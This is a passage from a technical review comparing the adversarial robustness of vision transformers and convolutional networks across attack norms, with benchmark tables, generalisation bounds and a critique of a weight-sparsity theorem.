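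The choice of attack may also have favoured transformers. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, point out that common attacks mostly perturb high frequencies, which convolutional networks rely on more than transformers do. They designed attacks that alter either the magnitude (strength) or the phase (position) of each wave in the image. When the attacks were fairly strong, transformers were more vulnerable than ResNets to both, though they were at least as robust to ordinary pixel changes. The phase attacks on transformers mainly distorted low frequencies.

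In a related test, Kim and colleagues combined the Fourier magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B labeled the combined image as the phase image in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. These networks also had only ordinary training. Transformers seem to have a different weakness in frequency from convolutional networks, and that difference is a poor basis for predicting that they will withstand unseen attacks in general.

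Adversarial training changes which frequencies harm convolutional networks. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from adversarial images, then gradually restored them. The low-frequency part of the images was almost harmless to normally trained convolutional networks, but it lowered the accuracy of normally trained transformers by 10 to 20 points compared with clean images filtered in the same way. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet, low and middle frequencies also did damage, much as in the normally trained transformers. Chen and colleagues didn't test any adversarially trained transformers, so their results don't show whether the two families still differ after such training.

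Adversarial training can also change how attention filters an image. Croce and Hein compared attention maps from the last block of DeiT-S, which show where the class token collects its information. After ordinary training, the maps were mostly sparse and resembled one another. After ℓ∞ adversarial training, they concentrated on the object, with different maps covering different parts of it.

### Isotropic ConvNeXt against ViT

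The closest comparison on ImageNet is between ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which both keep a 14×14 grid throughout and have about 22 million parameters. ViT can connect any two positions in one layer, using attention weights that depend on the image. Isotropic ConvNeXt applies the same 7×7 filters to every image and needs at least five blocks to carry information across the grid. If either property of attention protected ViT, its robustness should transfer to unseen attacks better than ConvNeXt's.

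Singh and colleagues trained both networks with each stem at all four steps of their recipe. Each row below adds one change to the row above it. "Iso" stands for isotropic ConvNeXt-S.

| Stem | Training | ℓ∞, Iso | ℓ∞, ViT | ℓ2, Iso | ℓ2, ViT | ℓ1, Iso | ℓ1, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Random weights | 31.7 | 31.8 | 20.8 | 35.5 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| Patch | + clean pretraining | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
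| Patch | + heavy augmentation | 38.5 | 39.2 | 36.5 | 37.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| Patch | + 300 epochs | 44.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 33.5 | 34.4 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 20.4 |
| Convolutional | + clean pretraining | 41.8 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 26.9 | 23.2 |
| Convolutional | + heavy augmentation | 42.1 | 44.0 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 28.9 | 25.9 |
| Convolutional | + 300 epochs | 45.9 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 27.9 | 26.7 |

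With the convolutional stem and the longest training, ViT and isotropic ConvNeXt are about a point apart in each unseen norm. ViT is ahead in ℓ2 and ConvNeXt in ℓ1.

ViT clearly wins only in the first row, where it starts from random weights with a patch stem and leads by 14.7 points in ℓ2 and 11.1 in ℓ1. Underfitting can't explain this gap, because the networks are almost equal under ℓ∞ attack and within a point of each other on clean images. The network without attention is about as weak in the unseen norms as an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Attention can therefore make a large difference in some circumstances.

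Either clean pretraining or a convolutional stem compensates for the lack of attention. With either change, isotropic ConvNeXt gains 13 to 20 points in each unseen norm and overtakes a ViT with the same change. Over the seven rows after the first, the two architectures are nearly equal on average in ℓ2, and isotropic ConvNeXt leads by an average of 2.4 points in ℓ1.

With the convolutional stem, ViT has higher ℓ∞ accuracy at every step, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and lower ℓ1 accuracy. If attention prevented norm overfitting, we would expect the opposite. However, these are single runs, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

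The networks differ in ways other than attention. A depthwise convolution has far fewer weights than an attention layer, so isotropic ConvNeXt-S uses 18 blocks to reach the same size as ViT-S with 12. Their pretrained weights also came from different sources, which could explain some of the small gaps but not the results with random starting weights, where isotropic ConvNeXt does much worse than ViT with one stem and slightly better with the other.

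InternImage-T, which also has no attention, gives some further support. After 50 epochs with the heavy augmentation recipe, it scored 48.5% against ℓ2 attacks and 25.9% against ℓ1 attacks, compared with 47.1% and 25.9% for ViT-S with a convolutional stem.

### Attention stages in CoAtNet

Liu and colleagues also replaced attention with convolution in the hybrid CoAtNet, using CIFAR-10. They kept the first of its four stages convolutional, because attention there needs too much memory, and replaced attention in the others, starting from the last. In the table, C stands for a convolutional stage and T for an attention stage.

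| Stages | Clean | ℓ∞ (AutoAttack) | ℓ2 (PGD) | ℓ1 (PGD) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-T-T-T | 74.25 | 37.27 | 31.95 | 40.15 | 30.30 |
| C-T-T-C | 77.84 | 37.89 | 31.61 | 39.88 | 29.96 |
| C-T-C-C | 78.71 | 34.56 | 27.84 | 37.19 | 26.69 |
| C-C-C-C | 79.14 | 35.59 | 29.03 | 38.68 | 27.64 |

They concluded that more attention makes the weights sparser and so might improve robustness to unseen attacks. Worst-case accuracy falls by 2.7 points from the first row to the last, but almost all of the drop comes from replacing attention in the third stage, and removing the last attention stage raises accuracy in every column. The CoAtNet in the main comparison of 20 networks scored 32.17%, higher than all four versions here, so other details of the design or training matter about as much as the number of attention stages.

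Accuracy on the trained attack also falls by 1.7 points, so unseen norms don't explain the whole drop. The network with three attention stages keeps 81% of its ℓ∞ accuracy in the worst case, and the network with none keeps 78%.

The fully convolutional CoAtNet still has almost twice ResNet's worst-case accuracy of 14.32% and beats all six convolutional networks in the main comparison. Underfitting may account for some of this, because its clean accuracy is almost nine points below ResNet's and its ℓ∞ accuracy is almost ten points below. But even without attention, CoAtNet clearly still behaves differently from ResNet.

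### Smoothing and global mixing without attention

PoolFormer and MLP-Mixer help separate the reasons given for attention's robustness. PoolFormer smooths locally and MLP-Mixer mixes globally, both with fixed weights. On CIFAR-10, their worst-case accuracies were 27.36% and 27.42%, about two points below ViT's 29.24%.

PoolFormer is the more useful comparison because it was slightly more robust than ViT to the trained attack (38.93% against 38.00%). It trailed ViT by two points under ℓ2 attack and five under ℓ1. Local averaging therefore comes fairly close to attention in robustness. This is compatible with the smoothing explanation but doesn't support a special role for attention or global mixing. MLP-Mixer's clean accuracy was only 62.86%, so its even scores across attacks could easily come from underfitting.

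The MLP-Mixer result is also a reason to doubt that tests on normally trained networks can predict robustness to unseen attacks after adversarial training. In Shao and colleagues' frequency test, MLP-Mixer was almost as weak as ResNet-50 against high-frequency perturbations. ConvNeXt was equally weak, but after adversarial training on ImageNet it withstands ℓ1 attacks several times better than ResNet-50.

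XCiT is usually grouped with the transformers, but Croce and Hein explain that its cross-covariance attention computes weights between channels instead of positions, and that each block adds two depthwise convolutions so that patches can exchange information. In their tests of ℓ∞-trained networks, XCiT-S scored 45.3% under ℓ2 attack and 22.2% under ℓ1, compared with 40.1% and 21.7% for DeiT-S. Transformers therefore don't need ordinary attention between positions to reach that level of transfer.

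### Window and global attention

Liu and colleagues cite Swin, which limits attention to local windows, as evidence that global attention protects better. On CIFAR-10, Swin beat ViT by 3.3 points under ℓ∞ AutoAttack but trailed it by 4.3 under ℓ2 and 8.8 under ℓ1. On Imagenette, however, the two models' worst-case accuracies were within a point of each other.

ImageNet gives a result similar to CIFAR-10's. Singh and colleagues tested a ViT-B and a Swin-B that had both been through the EasyRobust recipe:

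| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 70.42 | 43.02 | 47.26 | 27.08 |
| Swin-B | 74.76 | 48.10 | 44.42 | 18.04 |

The difference in ℓ1 robustness is large, but Swin also lowers its resolution in stages and uses smaller patches, which hurt transfer even in ViT. PoolFormer mixes information over a smaller area than Swin but had higher worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. A fair test would restrict attention to windows inside an otherwise unchanged ViT.

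Park and Kim ran that kind of test without adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a ViT with attention limited to 5×5 areas had lower error on both training and test images than one with attention over the whole 8×8 grid. They concluded that attention helps because its weights depend on the image, and that its long range hurts. This result concerns ordinary accuracy, but it weakens the assumption that attention is useful because it mixes information globally.

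Shao and colleagues attribute Swin's weakness when it is not adversarially trained to its attention windows. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet radius, Swin-S scored 7.9% and DeiT-S scored 30.2%. ConvNeXt-S, which has a similar layout to Swin-S but no attention, scored 15.9%. Local attention alone is unlikely to be the cause if replacing it with local convolution improves robustness.

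### The lead of ViT-B over ConvNeXt-B

The strongest remaining evidence for attention is ViT-B's lead of seven to nine points over ConvNeXt-B in the unseen norms on ImageNet. But the two networks also differ in layout, since only ViT-B keeps a constant resolution. An isotropic ConvNeXt, which also keeps a constant resolution, would separate the two effects if it were the same size, but Singh and colleagues tested only the small version. Among the small networks with convolutional stems and 300 epochs of training, switching from ConvNeXt-T to isotropic ConvNeXt-S raised robustness by 0.8 points in ℓ2 and 3.4 in ℓ1. Switching from isotropic ConvNeXt-S to ViT-S raised it by 1.2 points in ℓ2 and lowered it by 1.2 in ℓ1. Layout therefore mattered more than attention for ℓ1 in these small networks, though the differences are too small to say much about networks four times the size.

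Comparing Swin-B with ConvNeXt-B gives a rough estimate of attention's effect in larger networks, because their layouts are similar. When one group trained both for 300 epochs with three attack steps, their ℓ∞ accuracies were almost equal, but Swin-B was ahead by 3.2 points in ℓ2 and 2.7 in ℓ1. If attention explains those gaps, it would account for less than half of ViT-B's lead. Global attention might help more than Swin's windowed attention, but results from large networks so far don't distinguish its effect from that of ViT's constant resolution.

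## The theoretical argument from weight sparsity

In experiments, replacing attention with convolution usually makes little difference to how well robustness transfers. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue on theoretical grounds that attention should help, because it makes weights sparse (mostly close to zero) and networks with sparse weights generalise better after adversarial training. The claim that sparse weights improve generalisation starts from proofs about linear classifiers, which they extend to a simplified transformer. Those proofs concern the gap in performance between training and test images under a single kind of attack. For attacks in other norms, sparse weights can make a linear classifier less robust.

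### Rademacher complexity

A set of classifiers that can fit any labels, even random ones, can also fit the accidents of a training set. High training accuracy is then a poor guide to accuracy on new images. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Take $n$ training images and give each a random label $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the function $f$ in the set $F$ whose outputs match these labels best. The complexity is the average match over all random labellings:

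$$R_S(F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose there are two images and every classifier outputs +1 or −1. If $F$ contains a single classifier, its matches and mismatches cancel out on average, and the complexity is 0. If $F$ contains one classifier that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, it can fit both labels whenever they are equal, which happens half the time. The sum is 2 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is 0.5. If $F$ can produce all four possible labellings, the complexity is 1, and a perfect score on the two training images is no evidence of accuracy on a third.

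A standard theorem turns this into a limit on test loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β, every function in the set satisfies

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2R_S(\ell_F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_S(\ell_F)$ is the complexity of the functions' losses. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied the theorem to the adversarial loss, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause within the allowed radius. They wanted to explain results such as those of a ResNet that classified about 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. The attack was the same in both cases.

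### Linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every value by ε, and does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight. Each move costs the classifier ε times the size of that weight, so the total damage is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights:

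$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\langle w,x'\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The first term on the right is the clean margin, which is positive when the classifier is correct. The second is the penalty for the attack.

Yin and colleagues then considered all linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most $W$. If $F$ is this set and $\tilde F$ is the same set under attack, then

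$$\max\left\{R_S(F),\; c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}\right\}\le R_S(\tilde F)\le R_S(F)+\varepsilon W\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is 1 for an ℓ1 limit on the weights ($p$ = 1) and about 55 for an ℓ2 limit ($p$ = 2). The factor also appears in the lower bound, so a tighter proof couldn't remove it.

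An ℓ1 limit on the weights removes the dependence on dimension because the attack penalty is ε times their ℓ1 norm. If that norm is at most $W$, the penalty is at most ε$W$, however many values the image has. An ℓ2 limit is less restrictive. For example, 3,072 equal weights of about 0.018 have an ℓ2 norm of 1 but an ℓ1 norm of about 55.

Limiting the ℓ1 norm of the weights favours sparse weights. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have an ℓ2 norm of about 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42. In training, an ℓ1 penalty pulls small weights towards zero as strongly as large ones, so many weights reach zero, whereas an ℓ2 penalty pulls less strongly as a weight shrinks.

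But this is only a tendency, because a hundred weights of 0.01 have the same ℓ1 norm as a single weight of 1. Liu and colleagues measure sparsity by the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest weight, whereas the bound uses the ℓ1 norm. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves that share unchanged but makes the ℓ1 norm ten times as large.

Yin and colleagues' experiments with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, agreed with their theory. For linear classifiers trained on 1,000 digits, a stronger ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap in performance between attacked training images and attacked test images. Enlarging the images from 14×14 to 56×56 pixels widened the gap, even with each image's ℓ2 norm held constant. An ℓ1 penalty also narrowed the gap in a four-layer network whose first two layers were convolutional, so a network without attention can also benefit. All the experiments used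 ℓ∞ attacks in both training and testing.

Even in that setting, an ℓ1 limit isn't always best. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the limit $W$ also depends on the choice of norm. If the correct classifier has 3,072 weights of 1, its ℓ1 norm is 3,072. Its ℓ2 norm is 55, but the dimension factor multiplies this by another 55, so the attack term is the same under both limits. If it has a single weight of 1, the term is 55 times smaller with the ℓ1 limit.

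Tsilivis and colleagues use bounds of this kind to predict that ℓ1 limits on the weights help against ℓ∞ attacks when the correct weights are sparse. When the correct weights are dense, ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits should do about equally well on dense inputs, and ℓ2 limits should do better on sparse inputs. The benefit of sparse weights therefore depends on the task.

The same paper gives some evidence that architecture can influence the weights in a useful way. Tsilivis and colleagues rewrote each weight of a linear classifier as the difference of two squares. The new model can represent the same functions, but gradient descent reaches a different solution. In simulations with Gaussian data, this solution had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy under ℓ∞ attack. An architecture can thus favour certain weights without an explicit limit on them, although this example does not involve attention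 or a change of attack.

### The theorem for a simplified transformer

Liu and colleagues extend the argument to a network of the form $f(x) = W_1\phi(A_1x)$, where $A_1$ is an attention layer, $\phi$ is an activation function and $W_1$ is a fully connected layer. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − β,

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i+\frac{K}{\gamma}+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

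with

$$K=\frac{4}{n\sqrt n}+\frac{60\,\|X\|_F\,\log n\,\log(2d_{\max})}{n}\Big((b_1s_2)^{2/3}+(b_2s_1)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The left side is the probability that some perturbation within the radius makes the network misclassify a new image. The terms on the right are as follows.

- The sum of $E_i$ is a strict form of training error. $E_i$ is 0 only if the network classifies training image $i$ correctly by a margin of more than γ, after subtracting a pessimistic estimate of the damage from an attack.
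- The term with $K$ would be there without an attack. It grows with the size of the weights and with $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared values in the training images. The numbers $s_1$ and $s_2$ limit the norms of $A_1$ and $W_1$, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ limit their ℓ1 norms. The largest layer width, $d_{\max}$, enters only through a logarithm.
- The term with ε is the extra cost of the attack. It depends on the ℓ1 limits but not on the number of input values.
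- The last term allows for an unrepresentative training set.

Liu and colleagues infer from the cost of the attack that a sparse $A_1$ should improve generalisation. They conclude that transformers' better generalisation may come from the sparsity that attention produces.

Their proof first looks at the gradient of the output with respect to the image. For a small ℓ∞ attack, the ℓ1 norm of this gradient is the most the output can change per unit of radius. The gradient depends on the slopes of the activation function, which in turn depend on the attacked image. To remove this dependence, the proof lets every slope take its worst value between 0 and 1:

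$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^{\top}A_1^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W_1)\,s$$

This maximum is still hard to compute, because the unknowns $s$ and $t$ multiply each other and the number of combinations grows exponentially. A semidefinite relaxation simplifies the problem by replacing the products of unknowns with the entries of a matrix $P$, which must have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entries above 1. The relaxation allows every genuine combination of unknowns and some impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the true maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had developed this method for two-layer networks, and Yin and colleagues had derived a generalisation bound from it. Liu and colleagues replaced the first layer's weights with $A_1$.

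### Attention as a fixed matrix

That substitution works only if attention is a fixed linear map. In a transformer, an attacker who changes the image also changes the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack redirects attention towards a patch, which would be impossible with a fixed matrix. Liu and colleagues write that an approximate linear layer can replace attention in some cases, but the works they cite for this include methods whose computation grows linearly with the number of tokens and whose output isn't a linear function of the image. The proof also requires the activation function's slope to stay between 0 and 1, which is true of ReLU but not quite of GELU, the usual choice in transformers.

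An ℓ1 limit on $A_1$ also does not obviously favour sparse attention. Each token's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so for 64 tokens the 64×64 table of weights has an ℓ1 norm of 64, whether every token attends to a single position or to all positions equally. The limit can act only through the values that attention averages. Liu and colleagues measure the sparsity of the stored weights that produce queries, keys and values, but the theorem does not directly limit those weights.

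The theorem also isn't specific to attention. Yin and colleagues' earlier bound for two-layer ReLU networks has the same constants and allows any matrix as the first layer. That includes a convolution, which is a very sparse matrix when written out in full. A 3×3 convolution connects each output to at most 27 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, so more than 99% of the matrix is zero. Global attention has no such built-in zeros. However, the full convolution matrix repeats every filter at up to 1,024 positions, so its ℓ1 norm can be large even though the matrix is sparse.

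Liu and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the generalisation gap for transformers. Showing that transformers generalise better than convolutional networks would also require a lower bound on the gap for convolutional networks that exceeds this upper bound.

That upper bound is also too loose to be informative about CIFAR-10. This can be checked with Yin and colleagues' version, in which $s_1$ and $s_2$ limit how far each matrix can stretch its input, though neither paper does the calculation. A network with these limits can't have a margin larger than $\sqrt2\,s_1s_2$ times the ℓ2 length of the image. If γ is small enough for every training image to pass the margin test, the term with $K$ comes to at least

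$$\frac{120\log(n)\log(2d_{\max})}{\sqrt n}$$

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this is about 51, but a probability can't exceed 1. A larger γ doesn't help, because more images then fail the test, which raises the training error. At this image size, getting the bound below 1 would take at least about 400 million training images, whatever the weights are. A loose bound can't show that one trained network will generalise better than another, though it can still hint at which quantities matter.

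The relaxation is a further difficulty because bounds on a substitute for the adversarial loss may not lead to meaningful bounds on the real one, as Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) warn in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* raises the same objection and derives a bound for deep networks without such a substitute. Awasthi and colleagues' general bound for networks with one hidden layer still depends on dimension under an ℓ1 limit, through a factor that grows with the square root of the number of input values times the number of neurons.

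### The training-test gap and the gap between attacks

Suppose, despite these problems, that attention did reduce the gap in Theorem 1. It still might not improve robustness to unseen attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the two issues. Let $L_S$ be a network's expected loss on new images under the attack used in training, $\hat L_S$ its loss on the training images under that attack, and $L_T$ its expected loss under the attack it later faces. Then

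$$L_T-\hat L_S=\underbrace{(L_T-L_S)}_{\text{gap between attacks}}+\underbrace{(L_S-\hat L_S)}_{\text{training-test gap}}$$

Rademacher bounds, including Liu and colleagues' theorem, limit the gap between training and test error under the same type of attack. Norm overfitting concerns a different gap, between robustness to the norm used in training and robustness to other norms. Liu and colleagues use the term "adversarially robust generalization" for both, which makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other. On CIFAR-10, however, ResNet fell behind PVTv2 only when the norm changed, which the theorem does not cover.

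Moreover, the dimension factor that makes sparse weights attractive under ℓ∞ attack can disappear in the other norms. Awasthi and colleagues generalised Yin and colleagues' bound to attacks in any ℓr norm, and the factor becomes $\max(d^{\,1-1/r-1/p},1)$. For 3,072 input values, it is:

| Attack in training and testing | ℓ1 limit on weights | ℓ2 limit on weights | ℓ∞ limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
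| ℓ∞ | 1 | 55 | 3,072 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ1 limit avoids the dimension factor under every attack, but an ℓ2 limit also avoids it under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Those are the unseen attacks after ℓ∞ training, so the factor is no reason to prefer an ℓ1 limit for them. Each row also assumes that training and testing use the same attack.

### A linear counterexample

Linear classifiers show directly what happens when the attack changes. Awasthi and colleagues' proof uses a general form of the penalty calculation:

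$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*},\qquad \frac1r+\frac1{r^*}=1$$

The norm $r^*$ is the dual of the attack norm $r$. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. An ℓ1 attacker therefore does damage in proportion to the largest weight, because the best attack puts the whole perturbation on the input value with that weight.

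The table compares the penalty per unit of attack radius for two weight vectors in 100 dimensions, one sparse and one dense. The example isn't from any of the papers, but it follows from the formula above.

| Attack | Norm of the weights | Sparse: (1, 0, ..., 0) | Dense: (0.01, ..., 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.01 |

The penalty under ℓ∞ attack is the same for both vectors, but the sparse vector's penalty is ten times as large as the dense one's under ℓ2 attack and 100 times as large under ℓ1. For an image whose 100 values are all 0.5, with the correct label +1, both classifiers have a clean margin of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker needs a radius of 0.5 to defeat either. An ℓ1 attacker needs a radius of only 0.5 against the sparse classifier but 50 against the dense one. Training against ℓ∞ attacks on this image therefore does not favor either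 classifier, although the sparse one is much less robust to the unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images can just withstand an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 on a given image. The largest ℓ1 attack it can withstand has radius 0.03 if only one weight is nonzero and 96 if all 3,072 weights are equal. The usual ℓ1 test radius is 12. Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task has the same structure, with one strong feature and many weak ones.

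The comparison assumes equal clean margins. Suppose instead that only the first of the 100 values is 0.5 and the rest are zero. The sparse classifier still has a margin of 0.5, but the dense one has a margin of 0.005. If we ignore the limits on colour values, the sparse classifier now withstands ℓ∞ perturbations 100 times as large and ℓ2 perturbations ten times as large, while both withstand ℓ1 perturbations of the same size. So sparse weights can help or harm robustness, depending on where the image carries information about its label.

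The example also doesn't settle what happens in deep networks. The effect of a small attack on a deep network depends on the gradient of the margin with respect to the image, which can be dense even when the weights are sparse. For example, if every neuron averages two neurons of the layer below, the output after seven layers can depend equally on 128 input values, although each neuron has only two nonzero weights. A small ℓ1 attack would do little damage to such a network. The counterexample therefore shows that sparse weights don't guarantee transfer, but not that they prevent it.

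### Theory with trainable attention

A more recent paper, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), develops a theory without treating attention as a fixed matrix. It studies a small transformer that keeps the softmax and learns its query, key and value weights during adversarial training. Benign overfitting means that a network fits its training data almost perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new data.

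The theory assumes highly simplified images, each made of $M$ patches. The first patch contains one of two fixed signal vectors, which determines the label, and the others contain random noise orthogonal to both signals. The transformer has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. The attacker can move every patch by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. The proofs also require a small learning rate, small initial weights and far more input dimensions than training images.

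Let $\|\mu\|$ be the length of the signal vectors, $d$ the dimension of a patch and SNR the signal-to-noise ratio. If the number of training images times SNR² is large enough, Zhang and colleagues prove that training drives the loss on attacked training images close to zero, and that

$$\text{robust test error}\le\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The guarantee weakens as the radius grows. At half the signal length, for example, the exponent is only a quarter of its value without an attack. Once the radius reaches the signal length, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%.

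Attention's behavior depends on the perturbation radius. Under small perturbations, it learns to focus on the signal, much as in ordinary training. Under moderate ones, the attack cancels out this learning, every patch keeps a weight of about $1/M$, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio and about $M$ times as many training steps. In this theory, attention speeds up learning and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio required, but the main theorems don't involve sparse weights. Earlier work proved that benign overfitting also occurs in adversarially trained two-layer networks without attention, so it isn't specific to transformers.

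The theorems don't cover training in one norm and testing in another. Zhang and colleagues extend their ℓ2 results to ℓp attacks with $p$ ≥ 2 by rescaling the radius, since the ℓ2 norm is at most $d^{1/2-1/p}$ times the ℓp norm. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) For ℓ∞, an ℓ2 ball has to be $\sqrt d$ times as large to contain every permitted perturbation. A network robust on that larger ball is automatically robust on the smaller set inside it. This doesn't address unseen attacks, which are a problem because their perturbations fall outside the set used in training.

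Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks and report consistent conclusions about the amount of data and the signal-to-noise ratio. They note that their guarantees don't extend to attacks that limit only the number of changed values, because a single change of unlimited size can cause substantial error.

### Theory of transfer between attacks

Dai and colleagues address the gap between attacks directly. They split a network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier, and measure how far an attacker can move the features. For a set of permitted perturbations $N$, the variation is

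$$V(h,N)=\text{average over images } x \text{ of } \max_{u,\,v}\,\lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert$$

where $u$ and $v$ are any two permitted versions of $x$, and the distance is Euclidean.

They prove that the gap between the training attack $S$ and a stronger attack $T$ is at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The constant depends on how sharply the final classifier and the loss respond to changes in the features. In their setting, $T$ always includes $S$, so switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 means testing on the union of the two sets.

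The trainer doesn't know $T$, so Dai and colleagues look for an expansion function, which bounds the variation under $T$ given the variation under $S$. No such function exists for unrestricted networks if training uses only clean images, because the variation under $S$ is then zero for every network. For linear features, they prove that a linear expansion function exists when $S$ and $T$ are ℓp balls, provided that the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching factor is bounded.

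Such a rule gives little information about an individual classifier, as the two 100-dimensional weight vectors show. If each vector produces a single feature, the two features vary equally under an ℓ∞ attack, but under an ℓ1 attack the sparse vector's feature varies 100 times as much. A rule that covers both has to allow for the larger variation. To explain differences between architectures, the theory would need a separate rule for each architecture, with evidence that one expands less than another.

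Dai and colleagues tested the theory in practice by adding a penalty on variation to adversarial training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the ℓ∞ attack.

| Network | Variation penalty | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 (radius 1) | ℓ∞ and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
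| ResNet-18 | No | 82.83 | 47.47 | 24.94 | 4.38 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 72.91 | 48.84 | 24.38 | 18.62 |
| WideResNet | No | 85.93 | 49.86 | 20.89 | 2.28 |
| WideResNet | Yes | 72.73 | 49.94 | 22.30 | 25.33 |
| VGG-16 | No | 79.67 | 44.36 | 30.82 | 7.31 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 77.80 | 45.42 | 32.08 | 10.57 |

The penalty greatly improved robustness to warping, but it changed accuracy on the combined ℓ∞ and ℓ2 test by less than 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by up to 13 points. It had a larger effect on a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks. When the test also included an ℓ∞ attack of radius 12/255, the penalty raised that model's accuracy from 6.44% to 13.43%.

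Without the penalty, VGG-16 was the least robust of the three networks to the trained attack but the most robust on the combined ℓ2 test. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack in both norms. The VGG-16 result matches Liu and colleagues' finding that VGG transferred better than ResNets. Attention can't explain the difference, since none of the three networks contains it.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict unseen loss poorly. They also don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. But they measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm, and in every case a linear function with a fairly small slope bounded the variation under the stronger attack.

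Variation also depends on the scale of the outputs. Halving all of a network's final outputs would halve its variation without changing its predictions, so a fair comparison between architectures requires measuring variation relative to the margin. Dai and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their measurements don't show whether variation grows less in a transformer than in a ResNet when the norm changes.

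## Measuring and changing weight sparsity

The theorem doesn't show that sparse weights help robustness carry over to unseen attacks, but networks with sparse weights might still do better in practice. Liu and colleagues found that their sparser CIFAR-10 networks generally had higher worst-case accuracy, though much of this pattern comes from the difference between convolutional networks and the rest. When they changed sparsity directly, worst-case accuracy changed by at most about two points.

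### How one weight can change the ratio

The sparsity ratio is the share of weights whose absolute value is below 1% of the largest weight. It can therefore rise when the largest weight grows, even if the other weights don't change. For example, if a network's five weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.003, the threshold is 0.004 and one weight is below it, so the ratio is 0.2. If the largest weight grows from 0.4 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.04 and the ratio doubles to 0.4. If that weight grows to 25, the threshold is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.8.

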